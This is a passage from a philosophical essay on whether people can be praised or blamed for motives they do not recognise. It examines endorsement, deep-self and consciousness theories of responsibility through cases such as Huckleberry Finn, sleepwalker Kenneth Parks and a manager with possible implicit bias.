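The endorsement can also be hypothetical. People seldom review their desires before acting, so Gorman asks what they would endorse if they did. On this view, an action with an unconscious motive can still be attributable to the agent.

A further condition comes from an example by the philosopher Michael Bratman. An addict knows that his craving will soon overpower him and that resisting it will be extremely painful, so he decides to take the drug now. He endorses acting on the craving, but only to be rid of it. Gorman thinks it would be odd if giving in sensibly made the drug-taking the addict's own, when taking the drug after a hopeless struggle would not have been. Endorsement therefore counts as approval only if the agent wants to act on the desire for some purpose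 besides getting rid of it.

On the full account, an action is attributable to an agent if and only if the states of mind that produced it, together with her other states of mind, make it likely enough that she would approve of acting on her desire if she reflected on it at the time. She doesn't have to think the action is justified. Someone who commits a crime for an unworthy former lover may see no justification for it and still want to act on her love.

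Gorman's account also avoids the regress. Frankfurt used endorsement to explain what gives a desire the authority to count as the agent's own, but then the endorsement's authority needs explaining too. Gorman requires only that the agent would identify with the motive to some degree.

### Tourette syndrome

People with Tourette syndrome make sudden movements or sounds called tics. According to Gorman, more than 90 per cent of them report that their tics are voluntary in that they play some active part in making them. They feel an uncomfortable urge build up and can postpone the tic with difficulty, but they usually give in to relieve the urge. Some tics consist of words, including slurs.

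Tourette syndrome is a good test of whether any kind of endorsement makes a motive the agent's own. If it did, most tics would be attributable to the person, because people want to act on the urge in order to end it. On Gorman's account, a slur is attributable to someone who enjoys hurting minorities, but not to someone who utters it only for relief. Gorman also considers a person who can let out an offensive remark now, when it would hurt one listener, or in five minutes, when it would hurt two. A person who lets it out now deserves some praise for choosing the less harmful moment, but no blame for the remark.

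The condition about relief might seem to excuse too much. A smoker might light up beside a hospital bed only to stop an ordinary craving, yet the act seems to be his. Gorman can reply, as with the offensive remark, that an act may be attributable under one description but not another. The smoker may want only to be rid of the craving, but he also chose to smoke by the bed to save himself the walk outside, and that choice is attributable to him.

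### The manager's imagined reflection

Suppose the manager stopped over a file and considered her reluctance. If she would give it no weight, the low score is not attributable to her as an act of discrimination, though her decision to score the file is still hers. If she would think, even briefly, that keeping the team as it is would be more comfortable, the discrimination is attributable to her, even if she would then decide in favour of fairness. It is probably also attributable to the manager who would shrug, provided her shrug means she is content to keep acting on the reluctance. Gorman can therefore distinguish the two women.

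The manager's reluctance may not be as foreign to her as a tic, even if she would wholly reject it. Her reluctance is an attitude towards the applicants, whereas an urge to tic need not involve any view of the people who hear the tic. Smith would say that the manager treats the applicants' ethnicity as a reason and can properly be asked to defend doing so.

Gorman's discussion of misophonia complicates this objection. In people with this condition, ordinary sounds such as chewing trigger intense anger at whoever makes them. A sufferer may shout at a dinner guest to close his mouth while knowing that he has done nothing wrong. Her anger is directed at a person, but Gorman plausibly denies that the outburst is attributable to her. However, she recognises at the time that her anger makes no sense, whereas the manager thinks that her low scores are fair.

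This difference creates a problem for the imagined reflection. Gorman says that we should keep the agent's mood as it was and not make her unusually well informed about outcomes or alternatives. But the manager has to learn that she is reluctant. Otherwise she would reflect only on her wish to mark down a stiff letter, and she would approve of it. Once she knows, she might be so ashamed that the reluctance fades. Or she might become defensive and decide that teams work better when people have a lot in common, although she had never thought so before. This second reaction is easy to imagine because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had not made.

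Philosophers call the general difficulty the conditional fallacy. We can't find out whether a man is asleep by considering what he would say if we asked him, because asking might wake him. Similarly, what the manager would approve of after discovering her reluctance may not show what she was like when she scored the file.

Gorman tries to avoid this by requiring the approval to come from the agent's state of mind when she acted. Approval does not count if reflection produces it by accident, for example by making her hit her head and change her mind. The manager's shame therefore counts against attributability if it comes from the commitment to fairness she already had, but approval she invents to save face in front of a colleague does not count in favour of attributability.

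This restriction is sensible, but it means that the imagined reflection adds little. To apply it, we need to know what the manager was already like, such as whether she felt relieved when applicants from the group withdrew, or whether she had ever made an effort to treat them fairly. If we knew enough about this, we would already know how her reluctance fitted with the other things she cared about, and imagining her reflection would mostly describe that fit. Gorman accepts that a defender of the account must show that there are facts about what people would endorse, and that these facts rest on dispositions that reveal something about those people. If the evidence about the manager is mixed, there may be no definite answer about what she would approve of, even though her reluctance did lower the scores.

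## Can a person be praised or blamed for a motive they do not recognise?

Frankfurt, Watson and Gorman all ask what an agent endorses, or would endorse. Other philosophers, called attributionists, think an act can be someone's own simply because it expresses her attitudes, such as what she wants, cares about or treats as a reason. She need not have chosen these attitudes or know that she has them. If an attributionist view is right, the manager may deserve blame for a reluctance she has never noticed. The best-known argument for attributionism, however, starts from a boy who seems to deserve praise.

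### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck runs away from an abusive home and travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape robs the owner. His conscience torments him, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two slave hunters ask him about the man on the raft, he finds that he can't give Jim up. He tells them the man is white, then scares them off by letting them think the man is his father and has smallpox. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

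Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement. Most examples involve doing something worse than one thinks one should, as when a dieter eats the cake. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*, call Huck's lie inverse akrasia because he does the right thing against his own judgement about what is right. They think readers take the lie as a sign that he is a good boy, whatever he believes about slavery.

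It matters why Huck lied. If he had protected Jim only because the men frightened him into blurting something out, he would still have acted rightly against his own judgement, but nobody would admire him for it. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, points out that people do the right thing against their own judgement for many reasons, including fear and inattention. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore add that Huck acts for good reasons. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly argues that someone deserves praise for a right act to the extent that she does it in response to the features that make it right. Huck responds to the fact that Jim is a person like himself. In a review of the book, also titled *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Driver explains that this is enough for Arpaly even though Huck cannot recognise this fact as a moral reason.

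Another of Arpaly's examples is a man who works with the mob and has decided not to go to the police. Over time he notices how wrong his involvement is, without consciously acknowledging it, and one day he surprises himself by calling the police, even though he thinks he is making a mistake. It is hard to deny him all credit, because he called in response to the wrong he had noticed, not by accident.

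### How many of the reasons must move the agent?

Arpaly's account requires a praiseworthy agent to respond to what makes an act right, but leaves open how much of it. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, compares two women who each give an unwanted cookie to Annabelle because it will make her happy. Olivia is an ordinary, kind person, while Trudy is obsessed with Annabelle and would hurt other people to please her. Only Olivia deserves praise, though both respond to the same central reason.

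If responding to one central reason were enough, Trudy would deserve praise. But if an agent had to respond to everything that makes an act right, hardly anyone would deserve it, because the full explanation includes such facts as that nobody else is hurt and no promise is broken. Harman suggests that Arpaly could reply that Olivia also responds to the absence of any reason against giving the cookie away, whereas Trudy doesn't care whether there is one. This reply distinguishes the two women, but it makes Huck harder to praise. There were some reasons to turn Jim in, such as the law, and Huck was surely not responding to the whole explanation of why Jim's freedom outweighed them.

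This problem is less serious for blame. If Trudy had given the cookie to Annabelle to make another child cry, we could blame her without checking that she was moved by every feature that made the act cruel. Similarly, the manager's reluctance can count against her even if it is not a response to everything that makes discrimination wrong.

### Is Huck unaware of his reasons?

Holton thinks philosophers have misread Huck. On Arpaly's reading, Huck acts for a moral reason but has no idea that he is doing so. Holton calls this moral blindsight, after the condition in which people can respond to objects they say they can't see.

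Twain's own notes suggest a different reading. When he read the episode aloud on tour in the 1890s, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In the version he prepared for the tour, Huck, on his way to betray Jim, says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck has no settled judgement by then, his lie does not go against one and so is not akratic. In a later version, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake whichever choice he made. Holton infers that Huck must already have seen some moral weight in his loyalty to Jim, since otherwise he would have had nothing to feel guilty about if he had betrayed Jim.

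Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly, because a philosopher could stipulate a Huck who is certain he is doing wrong. Holton answers that our admiration comes from many pages about Huck's friendship with Jim, so we cannot change Huck's psychology and assume we would admire him just as much. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, adds that the final part of the novel undermines the lessons philosophers have drawn from the earlier chapters. In that final part, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's cruel and needless games with Jim's freedom, which at least makes it less obvious how deep his regard for Jim is.

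Arpaly and Schroeder's other examples are not much better. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, the young warrior Neoptolemus tricks Philoctetes out of his bow and then gives it back, but he knew all along that the trick was dishonourable. They also cite Oskar Schindler as portrayed in Steven Spielberg's film, where he regards spending money to save Jewish workers as weakness. But the film is based on a researched book in which Schindler is disgusted by the persecution from early on, and Holton thinks he always knew what he was doing.

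Zoë Johnson King has argued that nobody can deserve praise for an act while having no idea what was good about it, because a person who has no idea that she is doing a certain kind of thing does it only by accident. Holton rejects this argument with an example from cycling. To turn right, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean into the turn. Most cyclists don't know that they do this, but they learned to do it and do it reliably, so it isn't an accident. Holton therefore thinks that moral blindsight is possible but rare.

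He thinks it is rare for two reasons. People like to think well of themselves, so someone with a good motive will usually find it. Sympathy also affects moral belief much as sight affects ordinary belief. If you feel for a man in trouble, you will tend to believe at once that he ought to be helped, even if you have been taught otherwise. Similarly, *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007) objects that Arpaly mistakes an incomplete and provisional commitment to principles for responsiveness the agent is unaware of.

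These arguments are fairly convincing about Huck. He notices that something is stopping him, and at most he misnames it. But for bad motives, Holton's first reason supports the opposite conclusion. The manager wants to think of herself as fair, so she has a reason to overlook her reluctance or mistake it for good judgement. Holton notes that in the documented cases of moral self-deception, people do something dubious and convince themselves that it is fine. A sceptic about moral blindsight can therefore accept that people often fail to recognise their worse motives.

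### The Whole Self theory

Arpaly and Schroeder used Huck to criticise theories on which one part of the mind, such as reflective judgement, represents the whole person. If only Huck's judgement represented him, he would deserve no more credit for saving Jim than for a sneeze that happened to scare off the slave hunters. They proposed instead that all of a person's beliefs and desires belong to the self, but that some are better integrated than others. On their view, other things being equal, a person deserves more praise for a good act, or more blame for a bad one, when the morally relevant attitudes behind it are better integrated.

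An attitude is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep attitudes. A deep attitude is firmly rooted and influences much else that the person thinks and does. Huck's regard for Jim is deep but conflicts with his beliefs about slavery, so Arpaly and Schroeder say that he would deserve still more praise if he had no racist beliefs. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal things she has no use for may connect with almost nothing else she wants, so she deserves little blame for acting on it. Arpaly and Schroeder allow that an agent may not be responsible at all for an act that is integrated poorly enough. It may be better to attribute such an act to a drug, say, than to the person who took it.

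None of this requires the agent to know about the attitude. On this theory, if the two managers' reluctance is equally deep, the one who would shrug at the averages deserves more blame than the fair-minded one, because nothing else she cares about conflicts with her reluctance.

Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, accepts that integration sometimes makes a difference. He describes Bill, a student who gets dangerously drunk and goes on a racist and sexist rant that shocks his friends. If Bill had privately enjoyed such thoughts for years, his friends could reasonably be angrier with him than if the rant were completely out of character. But Reis-Dennis doubts that the principle holds generally. He imagines two men who steal credit card numbers from restaurant customers. One never thinks about the harm, while the other is struck by it every time, then lets the thought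 pass and carries on. The second man is more divided, but he may deserve the harsher reaction because he saw the harm he was about to do and did it anyway. Reis-Dennis makes a similar point about Huck, whose act may be more impressive because he had to overcome his moral beliefs to do it.

The principle applies only when other things are equal, which gives Arpaly and Schroeder a possible reply. The second thief, unlike the first, pushes aside a thought that should have stopped him. Similarly, we might admire Huck both for his regard for Jim and for his struggle. The reply is reasonable, but it means that we cannot tell from integration alone how much blame someone deserves. The fair-minded manager has never had to push aside a thought about discrimination, so her case lacks the feature that makes the second thief's worse.

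### How can a desire exist unfelt?

In their later book, *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Arpaly and Schroeder base praise and blame on intrinsic desires, desires for something for its own sake. On their view, a person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that it manifests ill will or moral indifference, meaning that the ill will or indifference both helps to explain the action and makes sense of it. Ill will is an intrinsic desire for something that is in fact wrong or bad, and moral indifference is a lack of intrinsic desire for what is right or good. A right action deserves praise to the extent that it manifests good will in the same way.

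A person with good will must want the right thing under the concept used in the correct moral theory, but he doesn't have to think of it as right. For example, if morality is basically about respecting persons, Huck has good will in wanting to respect Jim as a person, even though he thinks morality requires him to turn Jim in. Good will can also be partial, as in someone who cares about honesty but not kindness. Trudy might then earn a little praise for wanting Annabelle to be happy, but Harman thinks she deserves none.

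A person can want something without feeling the desire. A father still wants his daughter to be happy when he is asleep or filling in a tax form. Arpaly and Schroeder explain this with a theory that Schroeder had developed earlier. According to the theory, desiring something for its own sake means that one's brain treats it as a reward.

They mean "reward" in the sense used in theories of learning. When things go better than expected, the brain releases a signal, in which the chemical dopamine plays a large part. This signal strengthens the connections that were active just before, making the person more likely to respond the same way again. On this theory, the father wants his daughter to be happy because the thought or sight of her being happy contributes to that signal. His desire also tends to make him try to please her and feel glad when she laughs. These are normal effects of the desire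 and not parts of it, so he can have the desire without them. He can also have these feelings and mistake their cause.

Suppose that the manager's brain treats the absence of people from a certain group as a reward. Whenever she finds a fault in one of their applications, the prospect of not hiring that person produces a small reward signal that strengthens her habit of looking for faults. She may feel only slight relief and attribute it to having finished another file. On the 2014 definition, she is blameworthy to the extent that her low scores manifest a desire to keep these people out or too little concern for treating them fairly. Her refusal of favours to friends is evidence that she isn't simply indifferent to fairness.

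The theory shows how such a desire could exist without being felt, but it doesn't help an employer find out whether the manager has it. The theory also needs to distinguish signals that come from something a person wants from signals with other causes. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that addictive drugs act directly on the reward system, which makes an addict's habits and cravings stronger than his desire for the drug would explain. This helps to excuse him, but it also means that a strong habit does not show an equally strong desire behind it. The manager's scoring may be partly a habit she picked up from colleagues.

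### Smith's forgotten birthday

Smith explains unrecognised attitudes through judgements instead of desires. In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005), she describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She had not chosen to forget it, but when she realised, she was mortified and phoned to apologise. She argues that what we notice and remember is connected with what we judge important. If a friend matters to you, her birthday ought to come to mind, so when it doesn't, the friend can reasonably ask whether she matters to you as much as she thought.

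In Smith's sense, a person can make a judgement without consciously reaching a conclusion. A man who has never thought about whether his colleague's opinions are worth hearing may find that he stops listening whenever she speaks. He has been treating her opinions as unimportant, and she can properly ask him why. Such a judgement may be hasty or confused, and it need not reflect the person's character, because someone might take such an attitude only once.

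Smith's test is therefore whether a response is of a kind that ought to depend on the person's judgements, and it doesn't require a deep self. This makes her demand for reasons easy to apply, and the person may have a good answer to it. If Smith had spent the week at her mother's bedside, her friend could still have asked why she forgot, but would have learned nothing bad about how Smith valued her. It is less clear what Smith should say if there had been no emergency and she valued her friend as highly as ever.

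### Sripada's account of cares

Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, keeps the idea of a deep self but says that it consists of what a person cares about. Someone who cares about children displaced by war in Sudan tends to be motivated to help them for their own sake, to want to go on caring about them, to judge that helping them is worthwhile, and to feel fear, joy or sadness depending on how things go for them. An ordinary desire may involve much less. You might happily take a pill that removed your desire for an ice cream, but at least part of you would regard it as a loss if a pill stopped you caring about your children.

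People can be wrong about what they care about. Sripada describes a man with a puritanical upbringing who believes he cares about sexual propriety. In fact he does not, and he may disapprove of sex because he cares about pleasing his family and his church.

For Sripada, an act expresses a care only if the care motivates it, by influencing the process that produces the act in favour of that act. Being one of the act's causes isn't enough. If a father worries so much about his missing son that he gets a headache and takes an aspirin, taking the aspirin doesn't express his love for his son. A care can motivate entirely outside the agent's awareness. For example, a film director who cares only about his own success sees his son win a prestigious award and feels nothing but jealousy. He did not decide to feel jealous, but his concern for his own success made him see the award as something that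 should have been his. His jealousy therefore expresses his self, and Sripada holds him responsible for it. By contrast, the sight of harmless spiders may set off a woman's fear without any support from what she cares about.

The account also covers some failures to care. A young father who goes to a club instead of his daughter's birthday party may have no motive to hurt her. Sripada says that the father ranks his social life far above his daughter, and that this ranking supports his choice.

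The fair-minded manager's reluctance is probably not itself a care, since she would likely take a pill to get rid of it without any sense of loss. However, she may care about feeling comfortable at work, and this may lead her to give lower scores to applicants she expects to feel uneasy with. Sripada thinks that a self can contain conflicting cares and that an act need only express one of them, so he could then hold her responsible. Michael Brownstein has applied a similar approach to implicit bias.

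But if one care is enough, it is hard to excuse Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who presumably cares about pleasure to some degree. Sripada replies that the addict ranks his health and relationships above the pleasure of the drug, so taking it does not express his self. Yet in another of his examples, a woman flirts with a colleague out of vanity, and Sripada holds her responsible even though she cares deeply about her marriage. The obvious difference is that she can resist and the addict can't, but Sripada denies that responsibility depends on being able to do otherwise. McConnell argues in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* that Sripada's account makes people struggling to recover from real addictions responsible for their relapses, which he finds counterintuitive.

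### Following a judgement that one does not care about

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller considers people who act against hidden cares that may represent who they really are. He imagines that Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over, as Huck believes he should. Enkrasia means acting in line with one's own judgement, and Rudy-Hiller calls such cases inverse enkrasia because the agent does wrong by following a mistaken judgement against what he really cares about without knowing it. In another case, a naturally generous young woman who admires Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness notices that she isn't living up to it and scornfully refuses to help a local charity.

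Both seem blameworthy. But if they do not care about slavery or selfishness, their acts do not express their cares, so Sripada's account seems to imply that they are not responsible.

A defender of Sripada could say that Huck must care about slavery at least a little, or he would not act on his belief. Rudy-Hiller replies that training or social pressure alone can lead someone to follow a rule. A person may keep kosher from childhood and then suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to her. The defender could also point to some other care, such as Huck's respect for property. Rudy-Hiller thinks this makes the account too easy to satisfy, since a similar move would use the unwilling addict's care for pleasure to make him responsible. Rudy-Hiller argues that the only relevant care is one that corresponds to the judgement the agent acts on.

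That restriction is open to question. On Sripada's view, people are often wrong about what motivates them, so what a person judges may be a poor guide to which care is behind the act. When the puritan rudely rejects someone's advances, he may really be acting from a wish to please his family, even if he sincerely talks about sin. Rudy-Hiller has a stronger case with a Huck who acts only because he has learned the rules of his society. That Huck would still be treating Jim's freedom as less important than a rule about property, and Jim could resent him for it however good his heart was.

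Rudy-Hiller concludes that people can show ill will without expressing anything deep about themselves. This counts against the view that responsibility requires an act to express the deep self, but it doesn't show that people are responsible only for motives they recognise. Huck's unrecognised kindness would not excuse him for knowingly betraying Jim. The manager's sincere belief in fairness also doesn't settle whether she can be blamed for a motive that conflicts with it.

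### Lapses that reveal nothing

Reis-Dennis goes further and argues that people can be blameworthy for acts that don't reveal any objectionable attitude. In one example, Johnny has agreed to collect his friend Camila from a bus stop. She calls in the morning to say she will take an earlier bus because a snowstorm is coming. Just afterwards he hears that a relative is seriously ill, and he spends the day on the phone to his family. The storm never comes, so nothing reminds him of the change, and he leaves Camila waiting in the cold. Reis-Dennis thinks she can fairly be somewhat angry even after hearing the whole story, and that Johnny owes her an apology.

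Someone who thinks that a lapse is blameworthy only if it reveals an attitude might say that Johnny's lapse shows how much importance he gave to the emergency, but he was right to give it that importance. Reis-Dennis then changes the story so that Johnny gets distracted by a mildly amusing video, watches a few more and loses track of time. People who care a great deal about their friends sometimes do this, so the lapse doesn't show that Johnny cares little about Camila. Reis-Dennis warns that we will misjudge people's characters if we insist on finding a deep fault behind every blameworthy lapse.

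Murray and Vargas's case of Randy, who forgets to buy the bourbon because he is thinking about a paper, raises the same difficulty. On Smith's view, one might suspect that he judged the promise unimportant. But he may have judged its importance correctly and would have stopped at once if he had remembered. On the 2014 definition, he may want to keep his promises as much as anyone does, so his forgetting need not manifest moral indifference. Sripada could say that Randy ranks his work above his promise, but a person can be absorbed in something without ranking it higher, as when a parent doing a crossword misses the sound of a child falling over.

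Attributionists can reply that if the lapse really shows nothing about how Randy regards other people, he isn't blameworthy for it. He might still owe an apology, as people often do for harm they could not have prevented. Reis-Dennis rejects the comparison because Johnny was at fault, unlike a careful driver who hits a child running into the road. But it is hard to say what his fault consists of. Forgetting Camila is different from being unable to reach her after someone slashes the tyres, and Reis-Dennis admits that explaining such differences would take a new theory of responsibility, which he does not provide.

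In *Who Knew?* (2009), the American philosopher George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She spends hours sorting out a dispute there, forgets the dog, and later finds it unconscious. Sher argues that a person can be responsible for a wrong act without realising that it is wrong. She is responsible if she had evidence that it was wrong, her failure to recognise this fell below an appropriate standard, and the failure was caused by features that make her who she is, including the attitudes, dispositions and traits that sustain her usual ways of thinking and deciding. Alessandra's readiness to throw herself into her children's problems, for example, may explain both why she is a devoted mother and why she forgot the dog.

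Sher can therefore hold Randy responsible without finding any disregard in him. Randy knew about the promise, should have remembered it, and forgot because of the same concentration that helps him write papers. This account fits the case well, but it is less clear why such a cause should justify blame. Many features that make us who we are have nothing to do with how we treat other people. If Randy's concentration reveals no fault in his attitudes, whether we may blame him seems to depend more on his falling below the standard than on the lapse having come from him.

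Murray and Vargas instead appeal to vigilance, roughly the capacity to keep one's commitments in mind and recall them when needed. Randy had this capacity but failed to use it well enough. On this view, Johnny is at fault for forgetting Camila but not for the slashed tyres, because only the forgetting is a failure of his own control. This explanation is better than attempts to find a hidden judgement in every lapse, but accepting it means giving up the attributionist claim that responsibility depends only on what an act expresses.

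The manager might be responsible in this way too. If she had good reason to compare her scores and never thought to, an applicant could blame her for carelessness without showing that she had any reluctance. Blaming her for the reluctance would be a different complaint. If she had misread the files, an apology for not checking the averages might be enough. But if an applicant lost a point because she didn't want him on her team, he could fairly expect her to apologise for that as well.

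## Must the agent be aware of what makes the act wrong?

Arpaly, Smith and Sher all allow that a person can be responsible for an act without realising what makes it right or wrong. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that they are mistaken, and that their own theories imply that awareness is required. If he is right, the applicants cannot blame the manager directly for discriminating, because she does not know she is doing it.

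### Levy's consciousness thesis

As Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy thinks a person is to blame for a bad act only if she is conscious of at least some of the facts that make it bad. She must also be conscious of them under the right description. A guest who knows only that he is pouring from the blue bottle is not conscious of poisoning anyone, even if the bottle contains poison. The condition depends on how the facts seem to the agent, so a woman who stirs sugar into her aunt's tea believing it is arsenic meets it.

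Levy presents this as a necessary but not sufficient condition. He thinks nobody ever truly deserves blame, for separate reasons to do with luck, but he still considers it worth knowing what blame would require.

The thesis does not require people to be conscious of everything that influences them, which nobody is. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, trainee ministers at Princeton crossed the campus to give a talk and passed an actor slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of those who thought they were late, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who were in no hurry. The students may not have known how much being late affected them, but Levy thinks those who walked past can be responsible because they knew they were leaving a man who seemed to need help.

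Levy uses "consciousness" to mean access to information, not what an experience feels like. The information must be guiding the person at the time, and ordinary cues must be enough to bring it to mind without anyone asking her a leading question. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (King and Carruthers 2022), which rejects the thesis, discusses his example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to meet friends that evening. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. The date guides her choice of necklace, so some part of her mind has registered it. But she has passed the wedding photographs all week without remembering, so she is not aware of the date in Levy's sense.

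### From broadcast to responsibility

Levy's argument relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed into a theory of the brain. On this theory, the mind contains many specialised systems, and most information stays within a few of them. When information attracts enough attention, the brain broadcasts it to the systems for planning, decision-making, speech, long-term memory and emotion, and the person becomes conscious of it. For example, a driver may steer round a pothole using visual information that his brain doesn't broadcast. If he notices the pothole, he can also mention it to his passenger, remember it the next day and decide to complain to the council.

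The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A person is conscious of a fact only when her brain broadcasts it widely.
2. Only broadcast information can interact with the full range of her beliefs, values and goals, so that she can notice a conflict and change course.
3. An act expresses her outlook only if what gives the act its moral character has been open to this kind of check.
4. She controls the moral character of an act only if she can respond to the facts that give it that character, which also requires the check.
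5. Responsibility requires an act to express the agent's outlook or to be under her control.
6. So she is not responsible for the moral character of an act if it comes from facts that her brain has not broadcast.

The claim about expression is meant for philosophers who base responsibility on a deep self. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, Levy takes the real self to be the whole of a person's attitudes, and no single attitude can represent it until the person has been able to weigh that attitude against the others. The claim about control is meant for philosophers such as Fischer and Ravizza, who require the process behind an act to respond to reasons in a regular and understandable pattern.

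### Kenneth Parks

On 24 May 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks got up from the couch where he had been watching television and drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home. He strangled his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. He seemed to notice the severe wounds to his hands only then.

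Parks said he had been sleepwalking. He had a history of it, as did many of his relatives, and two overnight recordings showed his sleep was abnormal. He was under extreme stress but had no motive, since he got on very well with his in-laws. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal.

Levy uses what he calls action scripts to explain how a sleeping man could do all this. A script is a practised series of movements in which each one triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Once someone has learned a script, it can run without consciousness. Caruso describes a woman who had taken a sleeping drug, got out of bed, logged on to her computer and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks. She later remembered none of it.

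Scripts respond only to the cues that practice has built into them. Parks could follow the road, but the script could not respond to a woman begging him to stop. He was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person, so this fact never engaged his concern for her or his belief that killing is wrong. Levy concludes that the attack did not express his values, and that the process behind it was not sensitive enough to reasons to count as control.

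King and Carruthers agree that Parks was not responsible, but for a different reason. They argue that his values had no influence on what he did because sleep had shut them down. Sleepwalking happens in the deepest stages of non-REM sleep, when most of the cortex is inactive, including the regions involved in making decisions and much of the network involved in evaluation. An unconscious process in someone who is awake need not bypass her values. This is a good reply, and it limits what the case can prove. Almost everyone accepts that an act which bypasses all of a person's values does not express them, so the disagreement is about people who are awake.

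### A waking case

Levy's main example of a waking agent comes from an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005). They asked participants to compare a man and a woman as candidates for chief of police. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Some participants read that the man was the streetwise one, and others read that the woman was. Both groups rated the man as better qualified, and both treated whichever strength he had as more important for the job.

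Suppose that one of these people sincerely rejects sexism. He was conscious of the thought that a police chief needs to know the streets, so he could check it against his values, and he found nothing wrong with it because it is reasonable. But he could not check his preference for a man, because he did not know it was influencing him. Levy accepts that the decision was sexist, but denies that its sexism expressed the man's outlook or was under his control.

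This reasoning is more convincing about control than about expression. The manager who would shrug if someone showed her the averages is as unaware of her discrimination as the fair-minded manager is, so Levy's premises excuse her too. Yet if she had been able to check her scores against everything else she cares about, she would have found no conflict and changed nothing. It is hard to see why the lack of a check should prevent the scores from expressing an outlook they fit so well. Levy could reply that an act may fit someone's outlook by coincidence, but the fit is not a coincidence if the manager marks people down because she is reluctant to work with them, and does not care about treating them fairly.

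### Evaluation without consciousness

King and Carruthers argue that a person's values also help determine what she becomes conscious of. At a noisy party, you may not notice the conversation behind you until someone says your name. Some system in your mind must have monitored that conversation and selected your name as worth your attention. Psychologists think this system compares sights, sounds and newly activated memories with the person's goals and values.

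On this account, the wife in Levy's example may have forgotten her anniversary because her mind registered the date and ranked it below the evening with her friends. Her husband could then fairly complain that she doesn't care enough. He would have less to complain about if an emergency at work had held her attention than if she had been choosing players for her fantasy football team. King and Carruthers extend the point, uneasily, to parents who leave a child in a hot car. If a parent's mind registered the danger and still gave priority to a meeting, the parent failed to show proper concern at that moment, however great the grief afterwards. They add that this would not follow if the parent's mind never registered the danger, and that we rarely know which happened.

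The mind can misrank possible objects of attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar model, in which automatic processes estimate how valuable it would be to attend to each thing. These estimates are sometimes wrong by the person's own standards. The wife's mind may have ranked the anniversary too low even though it matters to her more than almost anything else that week. So unconscious processes can involve evaluation, as King and Carruthers say, but a single lapse is weak evidence of what someone values.

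King and Carruthers also draw a consequence for criminal law. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent person is unaware of a risk he should have noticed. Someone who unconsciously registers a risk to others, and dismisses it before becoming aware of it, fits neither description well. King and Carruthers would place his guilt somewhere between the two.

### What if no attitudes are conscious?

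If Carruthers is right that people learn about their own judgements and decisions only by interpretation, these attitudes may never be conscious. In *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2012) noted that nobody would then be responsible for anything if responsibility required conscious attitudes. Rather than conclude that nobody is responsible, they argued that a theory of responsibility should assume as little as possible about how the mind works, and so should not depend on there being any conscious attitudes.

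Levy replied in *A role for consciousness after all* that this evidence need not worry philosophers, because what matters is whether people are aware of the content of their attitudes, however they become aware of it. Suppose the manager hears herself think, "I don't want another one of them on the team." Even if this sentence is only evidence of her reluctance, she can now compare its content with her belief in fairness.

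The reply works, and works even better for the thesis in Levy's book, which concerns facts about the act. A man can be conscious that he is holding a knife to someone's throat whether or not his intention is conscious. In their later paper, King and Carruthers reject a more demanding condition, that all the main psychological causes of an act must be conscious. Levy does not need that condition, so the possibility that attitudes are never conscious is not a reason to reject his view.

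Caruso (2015), in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible than We Think*, agrees with Levy that consciousness is necessary, but thinks unconscious influences are so common that this condition leaves people responsible for little. Levy's treatment of the hurried students partly answers this objection by preserving responsibility for acts whose nature is obvious to the agent. Discrimination is seldom obvious in this way, because a low score given out of bias looks much like any other low score.

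### How researchers measure implicit bias

The best-known measure is the Implicit Association Test. In its race version, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairing. If she is faster when white faces go with pleasant words, researchers infer that she has an automatic preference for white people. In a related method, evaluative priming, she sees a face and then classifies a word as positive or negative. Whitaker (2017), in *Owning Our Implicit Attitudes*, reports that white participants in a 1995 study by Russell Fazio and colleagues recognised positive words faster after seeing white faces than after seeing Black ones.

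The results often differ from what the same people say about their attitudes, which is why psychologists began to speak of implicit attitudes. But a difference in reaction time does not show that someone has a motive, since two ideas may be linked in her mind only because she has often encountered them together. A high score would not prove that the manager is reluctant to have certain people on her team, let alone that this reluctance lowered a particular applicant's mark.

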